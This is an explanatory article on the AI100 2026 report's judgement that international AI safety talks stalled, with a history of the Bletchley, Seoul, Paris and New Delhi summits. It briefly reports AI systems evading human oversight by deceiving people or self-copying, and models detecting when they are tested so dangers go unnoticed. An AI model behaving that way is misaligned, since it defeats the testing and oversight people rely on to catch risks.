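# The AI100 report of 2026 on stalled AI safety negotiations and US–China cooperation

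## AI100 and its 2026 report

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project that assesses the state of AI and its effects on society every five years and is intended to run for at least a century. It published its third report on 10 November 2026. Most of the headline findings concern the technology, its uses and its dangers, but some newspapers highlighted a judgement about diplomacy. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), an article in the Russian daily that draws on Japan's Yomiuri, AI100 found that international talks on AI safety had brought no progress, and that rules to contain the risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate.

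### Origins and organisation

AI100 grew out of a much shorter study. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. One team examined near-term opportunities and concerns, another examined more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third worked on law and ethics. In AI100's founding memo, *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) recalls that the participants finished in February 2009 broadly optimistic, with more open questions than a single study could settle. He wanted a programme that would keep returning to those questions, and thought a university would be its most stable home. He took the idea to Stanford in early 2014. The university accepted in June, and the project started that December.

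Horvitz did not intend AI100 to be a safety project. In the memo, he expected delays in bringing useful AI into hospitals, schools and cars to continue to outweigh the worries some people had voiced. Still, his list of 18 possible topics includes loss of control over AI systems, criminal uses of AI, and warfare. Rules between countries come up, if at all, under warfare, where he asks about new frameworks and conventions for autonomous weapons. The list does not mention governments negotiating over AI in general, as they have done since 2023.

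A standing committee with rotating membership runs AI100 between reports, frames the questions and publicises the results. It began with seven members, including professors from universities in the United States and Canada, and Barbara Grosz of Harvard was its first chair, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study*. Its present chair is Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and AI100 now describes its members as AI experts from around the world. The committee recruits a new study panel to write each report. Under Horvitz's plan, a panel works for about a year.

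Press accounts tend to confuse AI100's standing committee with its study panel. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, for instance, presents the standing committee as the panel that answers the questions. Headlines about a "Stanford report" add to the confusion. Stanford houses and administers AI100 through its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), but the study panel reached the verdict on international talks, and most of the panel members named in coverage of the release work outside Stanford.

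### The reports of 2016 and 2021

AI100 had expected to spend several years preparing for its first panel, but public interest in AI rose so quickly that the standing committee compressed the schedule (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*). Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the 17-member panel, which consisted mostly of AI researchers from universities and companies, with some scholars of law, political science, policy and economics. They brainstormed online, drafted the text in a single day at a conference in February 2016 and then revised it over several rounds. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out that September and covered eight areas of life in North American cities, including transport and health care.

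That focus left military uses of AI out of scope, and the panel did not try to cover other parts of the world. Grosz and Stone concede that the rush also made the panel less varied in geography and discipline than they wanted. They also wrote in 2018 that research and industry focused on AI for particular applications, and that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction", a claim that has aged badly.

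The standing committee, which Stone chaired by then, tried to involve more disciplines in the second report. It commissioned two workshops in 2019 for this purpose, in response to feedback on the first report, according to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). According to the abstract, the committee, which had expertise in sociology, ethics and economics as well as computer science, also developed the panel's questions. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the panel. Smith (2021), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released*, lists among the authors Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who works on military technology, and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who returned for the 2026 panel.

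The second report appeared in September 2021, a little over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the Humanistischer Pressedienst interview *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026), Iyad Rahwan, a member of the 2026 panel, says his predecessors were very positive about the potential for rapid progress but did not foresee the "ChatGPT moment", when AI became something billions of people use.

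### The 2026 report

The third report is titled *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Most of its recent advances came from "scaling", which means building larger models and training them with more data and computing power, without needing a new scientific idea at each step.

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, chaired the panel. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports that it had 12 members, including Walsh, Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. Norvig co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Hooker is known for research on large language models. Winter (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, names three more members, who work in Germany: Lucie Flek of the University of Bonn, Iryna Gurevych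 of the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Rahwan, who directs research on humans and machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. These seven members, including Wooldridge, all build AI systems or study how they behave and affect society. None has made a career in diplomacy or international law, which is relevant to what the panel says about treaties.

Rahwan describes the writing as an organisational struggle for busy people in different time zones. Some authors met during a conference in Singapore. They made the most progress at an intensive writing workshop that Wooldridge organised in Oxford early in 2026. Colleagues and the standing committee then gave many rounds of comments.

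The report centers on 12 standing questions about AI's advances, opportunities, dangers and effects on society. AI100 intends each panel to answer the same questions so that readers can see what has changed. So far they can compare answers only back to 2021, because the first panel had a different brief, about city life. Two special chapters each examine one subject in more depth, and one of them is about geopolitics. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the notice for Wooldridge's talk at Stanford on 18 November, calls these chapters "deep dives" and lists the geopolitics of computing power and data among the report's topics.

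The report opens with 12 "key takeaways", which most journalists worked from. One covers the strain that data centres put on energy and water supplies, and another covers the end of the assumption that photographs and recordings are trustworthy evidence. Military AI, which the first panel had set aside, now has its own takeaway, on its role in active conflicts. One of the twelve covers international governance. The panel warned that the report "will be out of date by the time you read it."

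### What kind of evidence it is

An AI100 report is the joint judgement of a group of experts who have surveyed existing work. The 2026 panel ran no experiment to test whether talks on AI safety were succeeding, and no government had to approve the report's wording.

Because the panel of academics and industry researchers is independent of governments, it can criticise both Washington and Beijing, whereas diplomats negotiating a text usually remove whatever embarrasses a participant. The members can also draw on knowledge from many parts of the field, and comments from outside colleagues and the standing committee offer some protection against one author's pet concern dominating the report.

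The drawback is that the conclusions depend on the members' reading and sense of proportion. A phrase such as "no progress" is not based on a measurement, and another dozen experts, with more lawyers among them, might have used a different standard. The panel also takes positions. Stanford HAI sums up a Financial Times article with the panel's view that society should treat the deployment of AI as a collective choice and keep itself in the loop. That is a reasonable position, but not an empirical finding.

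AI100's forecasting record also calls for some caution. Wooldridge's talk at Stanford was to close by asking why the 2021 panel, made up of insiders, underestimated how far scaling would go. This matters less for the 2026 panel's verdict on whether talks since 2023 have achieved anything, because anyone can check that against the texts governments adopted and the bodies they set up. The claim that rules can work only with both the United States and China is about what is politically possible. Agreement among AI experts is weaker evidence there, so the claim has to be judged on the reasons given for it.

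Two other publications are easy to confuse with AI100's. The first is the AI Index, which also comes from Stanford and began inside AI100 as a yearly complement to the five-yearly reports. Yoav Shoham sat on AI100's first standing committee and then on the Index's steering committee. The Index is now an independent initiative at HAI, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is its ninth edition. It runs to nearly 400 pages, with chapters on topics including technical performance, the economy, policy and public opinion. Grosz and Stone say the Index is meant to track the volume of AI activity, technical progress and the effects on society from year to year. It is therefore more useful for finding how a quantity has changed since last year, while AI100's reports interpret developments over a longer period.

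The International AI Safety Report is separate from Stanford's AI100 project. Governments commissioned it at the first AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers might reduce them. Its writers, like AI100's, are independent experts, but they work with an advisory panel from some thirty countries and several international organisations, and they do not recommend policies. A verdict that the talks have failed would be out of place in the report, which is itself one of the products of the process that AI100's panel was judging.

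### Frontier AI, declarations and binding agreements

Most of the talks concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, while a specialised system does a single job such as reading X-rays. A model that leads the field this year may be ordinary in two years. Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier AI therefore have to define it by something measurable, such as the computing power used to train a model, and revise the threshold as the technology advances. Frontier models are also very expensive to develop. The panel's fifth takeaway, in the list that Smith reproduces, is that a small number of American and Chinese actors dominate their development, which is why attention centres on those two countries.

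Governments can put what they agree on about AI in a declaration or a binding agreement. A declaration, such as the one adopted at Bletchley Park, has their political endorsement but creates no legal duty. It may commit them in strong language to cooperate or to test dangerous models, but a government that ignores it risks only criticism.

A binding agreement is a treaty or law that creates legal duties. Signing a treaty is usually only the first step. A state takes on the duties once it has ratified the treaty, which means formally consenting after any approval its constitution requires, and enough other states have ratified it for the treaty to enter into force. A country that doesn't join has no duties under the treaty. A law, by contrast, applies to everyone within its reach, which can include foreign companies that sell their products in the territory. Binding agreements can still go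 unenforced, since many treaties have no court or inspectors, and a vague duty may require very little.

Kommersant reports the panel's criticism that the declarations from the various meetings have neither legal force nor normative effect. Declarations lack legal force by definition. The claim that they have no normative effect, meaning that they do not influence how anyone behaves, is empirical and could still be false, because companies and ministries sometimes follow texts that no court could enforce.

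For that reason it makes sense to look for four kinds of progress. Governments may have agreed on shared texts, founded standing institutions that keep working after a summit ends, such as public bodies that test AI models, or accepted legal duties. States or companies may also have taken steps against the risks that they would not otherwise have taken. Talks can produce shared texts but little change in conduct, or an institution without a treaty.

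## What the panel concluded and how it was reported

In the eleventh of its twelve key takeaways, as reproduced by Smith, the panel describes international AI governance as "fragmented and increasingly framed in terms of national security", with little consensus among states on where it should go. This is milder than the newspaper stories that followed. The panel does not say in this takeaway that talks have failed, or name the United States or China.

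### The panel's own wording

The panel's complaint is that AI governance is fragmented, meaning that its parts do not fit together. Those parts include national laws, technical standards, company commitments and international texts, which differ in whom they cover and what they require. A company that sells a model in twenty countries may face several sets of rules, while a government that has joined none of the international texts faces hardly any. The complaint would still be fair even if a good deal has happened since 2021, because fragmentation implies that some governance already exists.

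Governments that frame AI as a matter of national security treat it mainly as a source of military and intelligence advantage, or as a weakness that an adversary could exploit. Two other takeaways suggest possible reasons. The panel calls military AI "a transformative force in active conflicts" and describes cybersecurity as a major area of risk, partly because people abuse AI and partly because powerful systems might cause harm themselves. The security framing makes safety agreements harder to negotiate because they usually require each side to disclose something about what its systems can do, and governments are reluctant to share such details about anything they regard as part of their defences.

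The lack of consensus on direction may be harder to fix than a dispute over terms, because governments that want the same thing can bargain over dates and thresholds. These governments disagree about what the rules are for. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that at the United Nations' new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the White House adviser who spoke for the United States emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The European Union's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. In the consultations beforehand, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (broadly, helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

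The connection to Washington and Beijing comes from the fifth takeaway, on the concentration of frontier AI in a few American and Chinese hands. There the panel records a concern about who will own the leading technologies and have access to them. This concern about dependence is separate from the concern that the systems are dangerous, because a country could have guaranteed access to an unsafe model or no access to a safe one. Middle powers, meaning states that have enough weight to shape AI rules but are not one of the two leaders, have reason to care about both, and may spend their limited influence on access.

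The panel discusses the rivalry between states in its special chapter on geopolitics. Judging by Stanford HAI's notice for Wooldridge's talk, computing power and data are part of that rivalry. A state can withhold either from another, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips. People who focus on the supply of these inputs will tend to see AI rules as part of the struggle over them. Those more concerned with accidents and misuse will look first for interests that the United States and China share.

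### What the 2021 panel said about governments

The second AI100 report also had a standing question on how governments should act. Its answer covered international policy cooperation and autonomous weapons, according to the outline Smith published in 2021. The 2021 panel was fairly hopeful. It counted more than 60 countries with national AI initiatives and cited several new multilateral efforts to encourage cooperation, though it noted that few countries had regulated AI specifically.

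At that time there were no AI summits and no government institutes dedicated to testing frontier models for safety. Governments have built much more since, yet the 2026 panel is gloomier. The panels' professional backgrounds do not obviously explain the difference. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* says in its preface that its authors mainly create AI algorithms or study their influence on society, and much the same is true of the 2026 members.

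A likelier explanation is that the panel now sees more at stake. In its tenth takeaway it says that risks once regarded as pure science fiction are emerging, and in another that military AI is no longer hypothetical. A panel that expects graver dangers will judge the same amount of diplomacy more harshly. The 2026 panel also had more diplomacy to judge, whereas the 2021 panel could only describe hopes for cooperation because the process later criticised had not begun. The change of tone is therefore poor evidence that cooperation between states has got worse in absolute terms.

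### Yomiuri and Kommersant

The harsher verdict reached many readers through two newspapers. Yomiuri, a large Japanese daily, ran its story on Wednesday 11 November, the day after the report came out. Kommersant retold the story in Russian at 7:52 that morning Moscow time (early afternoon in Tokyo). The panel wrote in English, but English versions of these passages are translated from the Russian, at least some of which was translated from Japanese, so they may not match the panel's exact wording.

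Kommersant puts four phrases in quotation marks:

- International consultations and talks on AI safety "brought no progress".
- Summits, treaties and declarations "appear in fragmented form".
- The declarations and final documents have "neither legal force nor normative effect".
- The United States and China regard AI development as a "competition that they must win".

Kommersant gives three further points only in paraphrase. The first is that discussion has shifted from safety to the economic benefits of AI. The second is that the panel doubts that the leading countries would comply with any rules or agreements. The third, which made the story newsworthy, is that rules to deal with the risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate.

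The exact wording of that last point matters. The panel may have written that effective rules would be difficult without the two countries, to which few people would object, or that no rules are possible without them, a much bolder claim that a single useful agreement among other states would refute. A reporter condensing a long chapter into a few paragraphs can easily turn the first claim into the second.

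Some of the reported phrases are close to the published takeaways. Fragmentation appears in both, and the idea of a contest that each side must win follows naturally from the takeaways' national-security framing. But none of the twelve takeaways covers the lack of progress in talks, the legal force of declarations or a turn towards economic benefits. Those points presumably come from the body of the report, most likely the geopolitics chapter.

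Kommersant's headline is also misleading about how long the talks lasted. It refers to a "five-year cycle" of negotiations on AI safety that brought no progress. In the article itself, the talks start with the AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023, and "five years" is the time since AI100's previous report. The panel was therefore judging about three years of negotiations. That is a short time for a treaty, so the lack of one is not necessarily a sign of failure. Diplomats in Geneva worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980 to 1992, even though they agreed on what a chemical weapon was. But frontier AI changes so fast that three years may be a long time to go without rules.

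Kommersant adds in brackets after Stanford's name that Russia has designated the university an "undesirable organisation". A 2015 law lets the Russian authorities give this status to foreign organisations they consider a threat to the state, and Russian newspapers print such notices to avoid breaking the law. The 2015 law also bans distributing an undesirable organisation's materials, which may have affected how the story spread. Kommersant's article links to Yomiuri but not to the report.

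### The argument step by step

Put in order, the reported points and the takeaways form an argument:

1. Since the British summit of 2023, governments and AI companies have held many international consultations on regulating AI.
2. The results are scattered, and the declarations have neither legal force nor any effect on behaviour.
3. Attention has moved from safety to economic gain.
4. The United States and China each treat AI as a contest that they must win.
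5. A small number of American and Chinese actors dominate the development of frontier AI.
6. Rules against the risks are therefore possible only if the two countries cooperate.
7. Even if rules were agreed, the leading countries would probably not keep them.

The fifth step appears in the takeaways but not in Kommersant's account. The argument depends on it because a rivalry between two countries blocks global rules only if those countries also control what needs regulating. Otherwise, everyone else could still make rules.

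The scattered results in the second step include treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. Kommersant reports the complaint about legal force only for the declarations and final documents of meetings. The panel could therefore believe that some binding agreements exist but are too scattered to help, which would be easier to defend than the claim that nothing binds anyone.

Whether the third step is true depends on the discussion. The American remarks at the UN's Global Dialogue fit the panel's description, but the European ones do not. The submissions to that dialogue fit it only loosely, because governments that want help with skills and computing power may be trying to catch up, or may want enough expertise to regulate AI at all. Even a real change of agenda would do limited damage if safety work continued in smaller meetings. It would do more if ministers had come to see safety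 rules as a burden to avoid, because the economic agenda would then compete with the safety agenda as well as take up time.

The fourth step of the argument proposes a mechanism, in which each government believes the other will press ahead whatever happens. Holding back would then mean falling behind without making the world safer, so neither holds back, even if each would prefer that both did. This would explain why the two countries sign texts that don't require them to give anything up. But weak texts are not good evidence of the race, since other causes would also produce them. Governments may be unsure which risks are real, doubt that any rule written today will suit next year's models, or simply be slow.

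ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story, made the claim in the sixth step on 17 September, before the panel published. So Yomiuri and Kommersant were reporting a familiar view that a group of AI experts had endorsed. The Associated Press described the obstacle a little differently, adding that each country saw the other as the problem. Inspections or shared tests might reassure countries that blame each other, but countries that each want to win have less reason to accept such measures, because their obstacle is not a lack of reassurance.

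The sixth step says that cooperation is necessary, not that it would be enough, and the pessimism in the seventh step suggests that the panel would not think it enough. "Cooperate" is also vague. It could mean a joint treaty, or that each country separately adopts similar rules for its own companies and lets the other see that it has done so. The second is far easier to imagine between rivals, and if it counts as cooperation, the panel's condition is less demanding than it sounds.

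The final step concerns whether the two governments would comply with an agreement, which is a separate problem from reaching one. The remedy for a refusal to sign is diplomacy, such as better incentives, narrower subjects or pressure from other states. If the governments would sign and then cheat, negotiators need verification, a way for each party to check what the other is doing. Kommersant reports the panel's doubts about compliance in one sentence and gives no reasons beyond the circumstances already described. The published takeaways do not discuss compliance.

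### The rest of the reception

Most of the coverage focused on subjects other than international governance. Smith lists it last among the report's subjects in the introduction to her article on the release. Constantin, writing for the technology site The Next Web, led with the limits of scaling and the economy, under a headline quoting the panel's line that AI "is not yet paying its way". Her political coverage is partly domestic, and she notes that American voters had rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the week before.

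The summary of Stanford's own news article, *The World Has Changed* by Shana Lynch, describes a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance". The same summary appears on Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. This is the closest Stanford's publicity comes to the newspapers' verdict, and it does not mention talks between governments.

Panel members in Germany spoke through their own institutions. Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *AI has become a major force shaping our world* is an interview with Iyad Rahwan, who according to its summary discusses generative AI, how power over AI is concentrating in fewer hands, and the problems societies now face. That concentration is why two countries matter so much to the panel's argument. The University of Bonn's release, idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), has a headline about how AI has developed, reached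 the mainstream and is changing society. The Lamarr Institute, a German centre for machine learning to which Lucie Flek belongs, emphasised her part in the report as a researcher from North Rhine-Westphalia. Its release, by Winter, summarises the subject as AI's impact on science, business and society.

Wooldridge presented the findings on 18 November at a Stanford seminar moderated by Russ Altman, a Stanford professor of bioengineering and an associate director of HAI. On the same day the Financial Times published *The Dangers of AI 'Handoverism'*, an article by the report's authors on AI deployment as a collective choice. Its argument is closer to the ninth takeaway, that the public has had little say in how AI is built and used, than to anything about treaties. In China, *人工智能百年研究项目 2026 报告发布* ("AI100 2026 report released"), a 2026 post on the financial site Sina Finance (新浪财经), announced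 the report on 22 November.

Much of the emphasis on failed talks and on the two powers thus came from Yomiuri, which chose that angle, and Kommersant, which repeated it. Editors are free to pick one finding out of many, and this one was arguably more important than the state of the stock market. But someone who read only those two articles would think the report was mainly about diplomacy.

No government seems to have responded publicly by early December 2026, and no critic seems to have challenged the panel's verdict on the talks in particular. This is not surprising, since AI100 has no official standing that would oblige a ministry to reply, and the panel blamed both Washington and Beijing. Their silence is not evidence that either government agrees with the verdict.

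### Four measures of progress

The four kinds of progress introduced earlier (shared texts, standing institutions, legal duties and changed conduct) need more precise tests before anyone can use them to assess the verdict of "no progress".

Shared texts include the New Delhi Declaration from the 2026 summit in India. Counting such texts or their signatories is not very informative, because the easiest way to gain signatures is to make the wording vaguer. A text is worth more if it is specific enough for someone to notice when a signatory ignores it, and if the countries that develop frontier AI have endorsed it. A promise to test a model for help with biological weapons before its release would be specific enough, unlike a promise to "promote trustworthy AI".

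**Standing institutions** need a mandate and members of their own. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has produced a preliminary report, qualifies, but a single conference does not. The US–China dialogue on AI reported from September 2026 in *AISN #82*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), is a borderline case. It followed discussions of AI at the UN General Assembly and during Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House. It will have become an institution if officials keep meeting, with a fixed agenda and people responsible for it, but not if the next meeting depends on how well the two presidents are getting along.

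**Legal duties** count once they are in force. The relevant facts are whom they bind, from what date, and what happens to those who do not comply. Domestic laws are harder to count. They are a form of governance, and a strict law in one large market can matter more than a weak treaty. But if a parliament would have passed its law without a summit, the law is no evidence that talks produce rules, even though it helps show whether such rules are possible.

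**Changed conduct** is the measure that matters most for safety and the hardest to apply, because it requires judging what would have happened without the talks. Suppose a developer promises at a summit to publish a safety policy and publishes one three months later. The promise may have led it to publish, or it may have already planned to. Observers can check whether it had such plans before the summit, whether similar companies that made no promise behaved differently, and whether it kept to the policy once doing so became expensive. Some of the most important conduct, such as delaying a model after a worrying test, may never become public.

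The list does not include attendance or enthusiasm. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) describes the Paris and Delhi summits as demonstrating growing international engagement, which seems to contradict the AI100 panel. The two groups may be describing the same events, since more countries can take part in a process each year without it placing new demands on them. Wider participation is useful if it leads to better texts or stronger institutions, but it can also make agreement harder by bringing in more interests.

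The claim of "no progress" is false if it means that nothing has happened on any of the four measures, because there are shared texts and at least one new UN body. If it means only that declarations are not binding, readers already know it. The claim is most interesting if it means that the meetings did not change how companies and ministries behaved. That is a strong claim, because it needs evidence that they would have behaved the same way without the meetings.

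The phrase can also express a comparison, as in Stanford's line about technology outrunning governance, which implies that governments have moved but AI has moved faster. On that reading, the claim depends on both what governments have done since 2023 and how much more dangerous frontier AI has become over the same period. The takeaways describe the pace of development as unprecedented but do not quantify the growth of the risks.

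## What the AI summits produced, 2023–2026

Governments have held four AI summits since November 2023, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The summit declarations largely support the panel's claim that discussion drifted from safety to economic benefit, although the drift was not steady. Governments wrote their most detailed text on frontier risks at the second summit, in Seoul, and the subject almost disappeared from the next two.

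### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, to reach a common view of the dangers of frontier AI. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States and China both attended and endorsed the final text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

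The governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies on them, including tools for safety testing. Each country could choose its own approach, and the only date the governments set was for another meeting in 2024.

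Some practical results came quickly. A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body to test models and research their safety, and that Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. Four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute pre-release access, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Access improved later that year, when the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

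### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals, but they also meant to follow up on Bletchley. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), some participants were to report to the leaders' session on how they were fulfilling their earlier commitments.

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three texts that governments adopted. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on a general declaration and a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. The United States joined all three texts, while China joined none. Chinese government representatives did take part in the ministers' discussions on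 safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The ministers gave innovation and access more room than the Bletchley text had, but they were also more specific about danger. They named two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks: giving non-state groups meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance when a system deceives people or copies itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. Agreed thresholds would have made it much easier to tell whether a government or company was ignoring a danger.

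That plan made little progress. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an expert discussion at the Paris summit, where people from the nuclear and aviation industries exchanged experience with AI developers. The British institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, organised the discussion, and the OECD also held a survey and a public consultation. But neither the statement that governments signed in Paris nor the one from New Delhi contains thresholds.

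### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host and participants from over 100 countries. The final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) gives priority to innovation, jobs, sustainability, international cooperation, access to AI, and making AI safe and trustworthy. The signatories announced a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed an observatory to study AI's energy use. France also secured promises of more than €109 billion in investment, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

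Safety takes up one short paragraph, in which the signatories praise the earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They promise further work on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. They do not mention catastrophic harm or dangerous capabilities.

China and dozens of other countries signed, but the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which all attended Bletchley, are also missing from the Canadian list.

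The American position had changed since Donald Trump returned to office three weeks earlier. In a speech excerpted by Reuters, his vice president, J.D. Vance, told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports. He also warned that countries buying cheap technology from authoritarian states would let those states into their information infrastructure. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, also wanted less red tape but, DW reports, still saw a need for regulation to keep AI trustworthy.

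People who worked on AI safety had expected the agenda to change at Paris but thought the host would still respect the process begun at Bletchley, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. They had reason to be disappointed, because the Seoul ministers had given the Paris meeting a specific task that the governments there did not carry out.

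### New Delhi, February 2026

India organised its AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 21 February 2026, around seven themes that included skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants hoped the summit would show how middle powers could shape AI and keep a few American and Chinese companies from taking most of the benefits.

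The declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day later than expected. Early news reports counted 88 endorsements. The official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration.

The endorsers "take note" of several voluntary projects: a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that countries can copy, and a network of scientific institutions. A separate platform is to collect tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. These promises would be hard to break because none requires a government to do anything in particular.

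This helps explain why Washington could endorse the text. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and head of the US delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the endorsement noteworthy after the US refusal in Paris. The endorsement is weak evidence of renewed American interest in international rules, however, because the declaration respects national sovereignty, favours adoption and relies on voluntary, industry-led measures, all of which suit American policy.

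*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the speech as published by the White House, is the most direct confirmation of the panel's claim about drift. Kratsios welcomed the move from discussing safety to discussing action and then impact, and announced several programmes to help other countries buy and use American AI. He doubted that the change was much more than cosmetic, because he thought too many international forums still spread fear. The American delegation thus thought that the shift the panel regards as a failure had not gone far enough.

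In New Delhi, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI also made new promises to study AI's effects on jobs and skills using anonymised data, and to extend safety testing to more languages. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, notes that safety was not a core theme of the summit. Better testing in Hindi or Swahili may catch failures that English tests miss, but the companies did not promise to withhold a model that failed.

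Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that the summit will focus on using AI for prosperity and on its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is therefore back among the stated aims, although the organisers could satisfy that wording without discussing frontier models. Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

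### How the declarations changed

The drift is easiest to see in the first and latest declarations side by side.

| Subject | Bletchley Park, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Recognises possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models | No mention |
| Safety testing | Gives frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing; governments are to develop testing tools | No mention of safety testing; supports "industry-led voluntary measures" on security and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks |
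| Access | Welcomes help for developing countries to build AI skills and capacity | Opens with the affordability of AI resources and access to them |
| Growth | Mentions growth and innovation as benefits to pursue alongside safety | Has its own section, on spreading AI through the economy |

The economic agenda was there from the start, as the Bletchley declaration begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and refers to economic growth in its first paragraph. The larger change was that governments stopped writing about the dangers. The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in the New Delhi text.

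"Economic benefit" is also too narrow a description of what replaced them. Much of the New Delhi declaration is about whether poorer countries will be able to use AI in schools, research and public services. The number of countries endorsing the summit texts had more than tripled since Bletchley, and most of the newcomers have no frontier developer to regulate. It is reasonable for them to care more about getting the technology than about testing it, and a host that wants their support will emphasize access in the text.

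The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only ones that both the United States and China have endorsed. China did not endorse the Seoul texts, which were the most demanding of the series. Vague wording has not always been enough to win both countries' support, since the Paris statement was also vague and the United States rejected it, mainly for its politics.

### The International AI Safety Report

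The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley came to focus more on frontier risks, even as the summit declarations gave them less attention. Bengio's team published an interim version for the Seoul summit and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out shortly before the New Delhi summit. It drops some subjects covered in the first, including privacy, copyright and environmental harm, to concentrate on frontier risks.

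One of its more worrying findings is that testing models before release has become less reliable. Models now more often detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. This matters for the Bletchley plan, which relied heavily on testing.

The report also shows that governments may take safety more seriously outside the declarations. In a foreword, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls safety and security critical priorities. He draws attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain ability. The declaration adopted at his government's summit that month contains neither.

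China was among the countries that nominated experts to advise on the second edition, but the United States was not. Many American researchers still worked on the report, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its industry reviewers. The American government's absence makes it easier for the United States, which has most of the leading developers, to ignore the results, though it does not make the science worse.

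### The safety institutes and their network

The United States founded its own AI safety institute soon after Britain, and several other countries followed. The Seoul statement of intent proposed linking them, and in November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network, which did not include China, was meant to share test methods and data and run joint exercises so that a result from one country would make sense in another.

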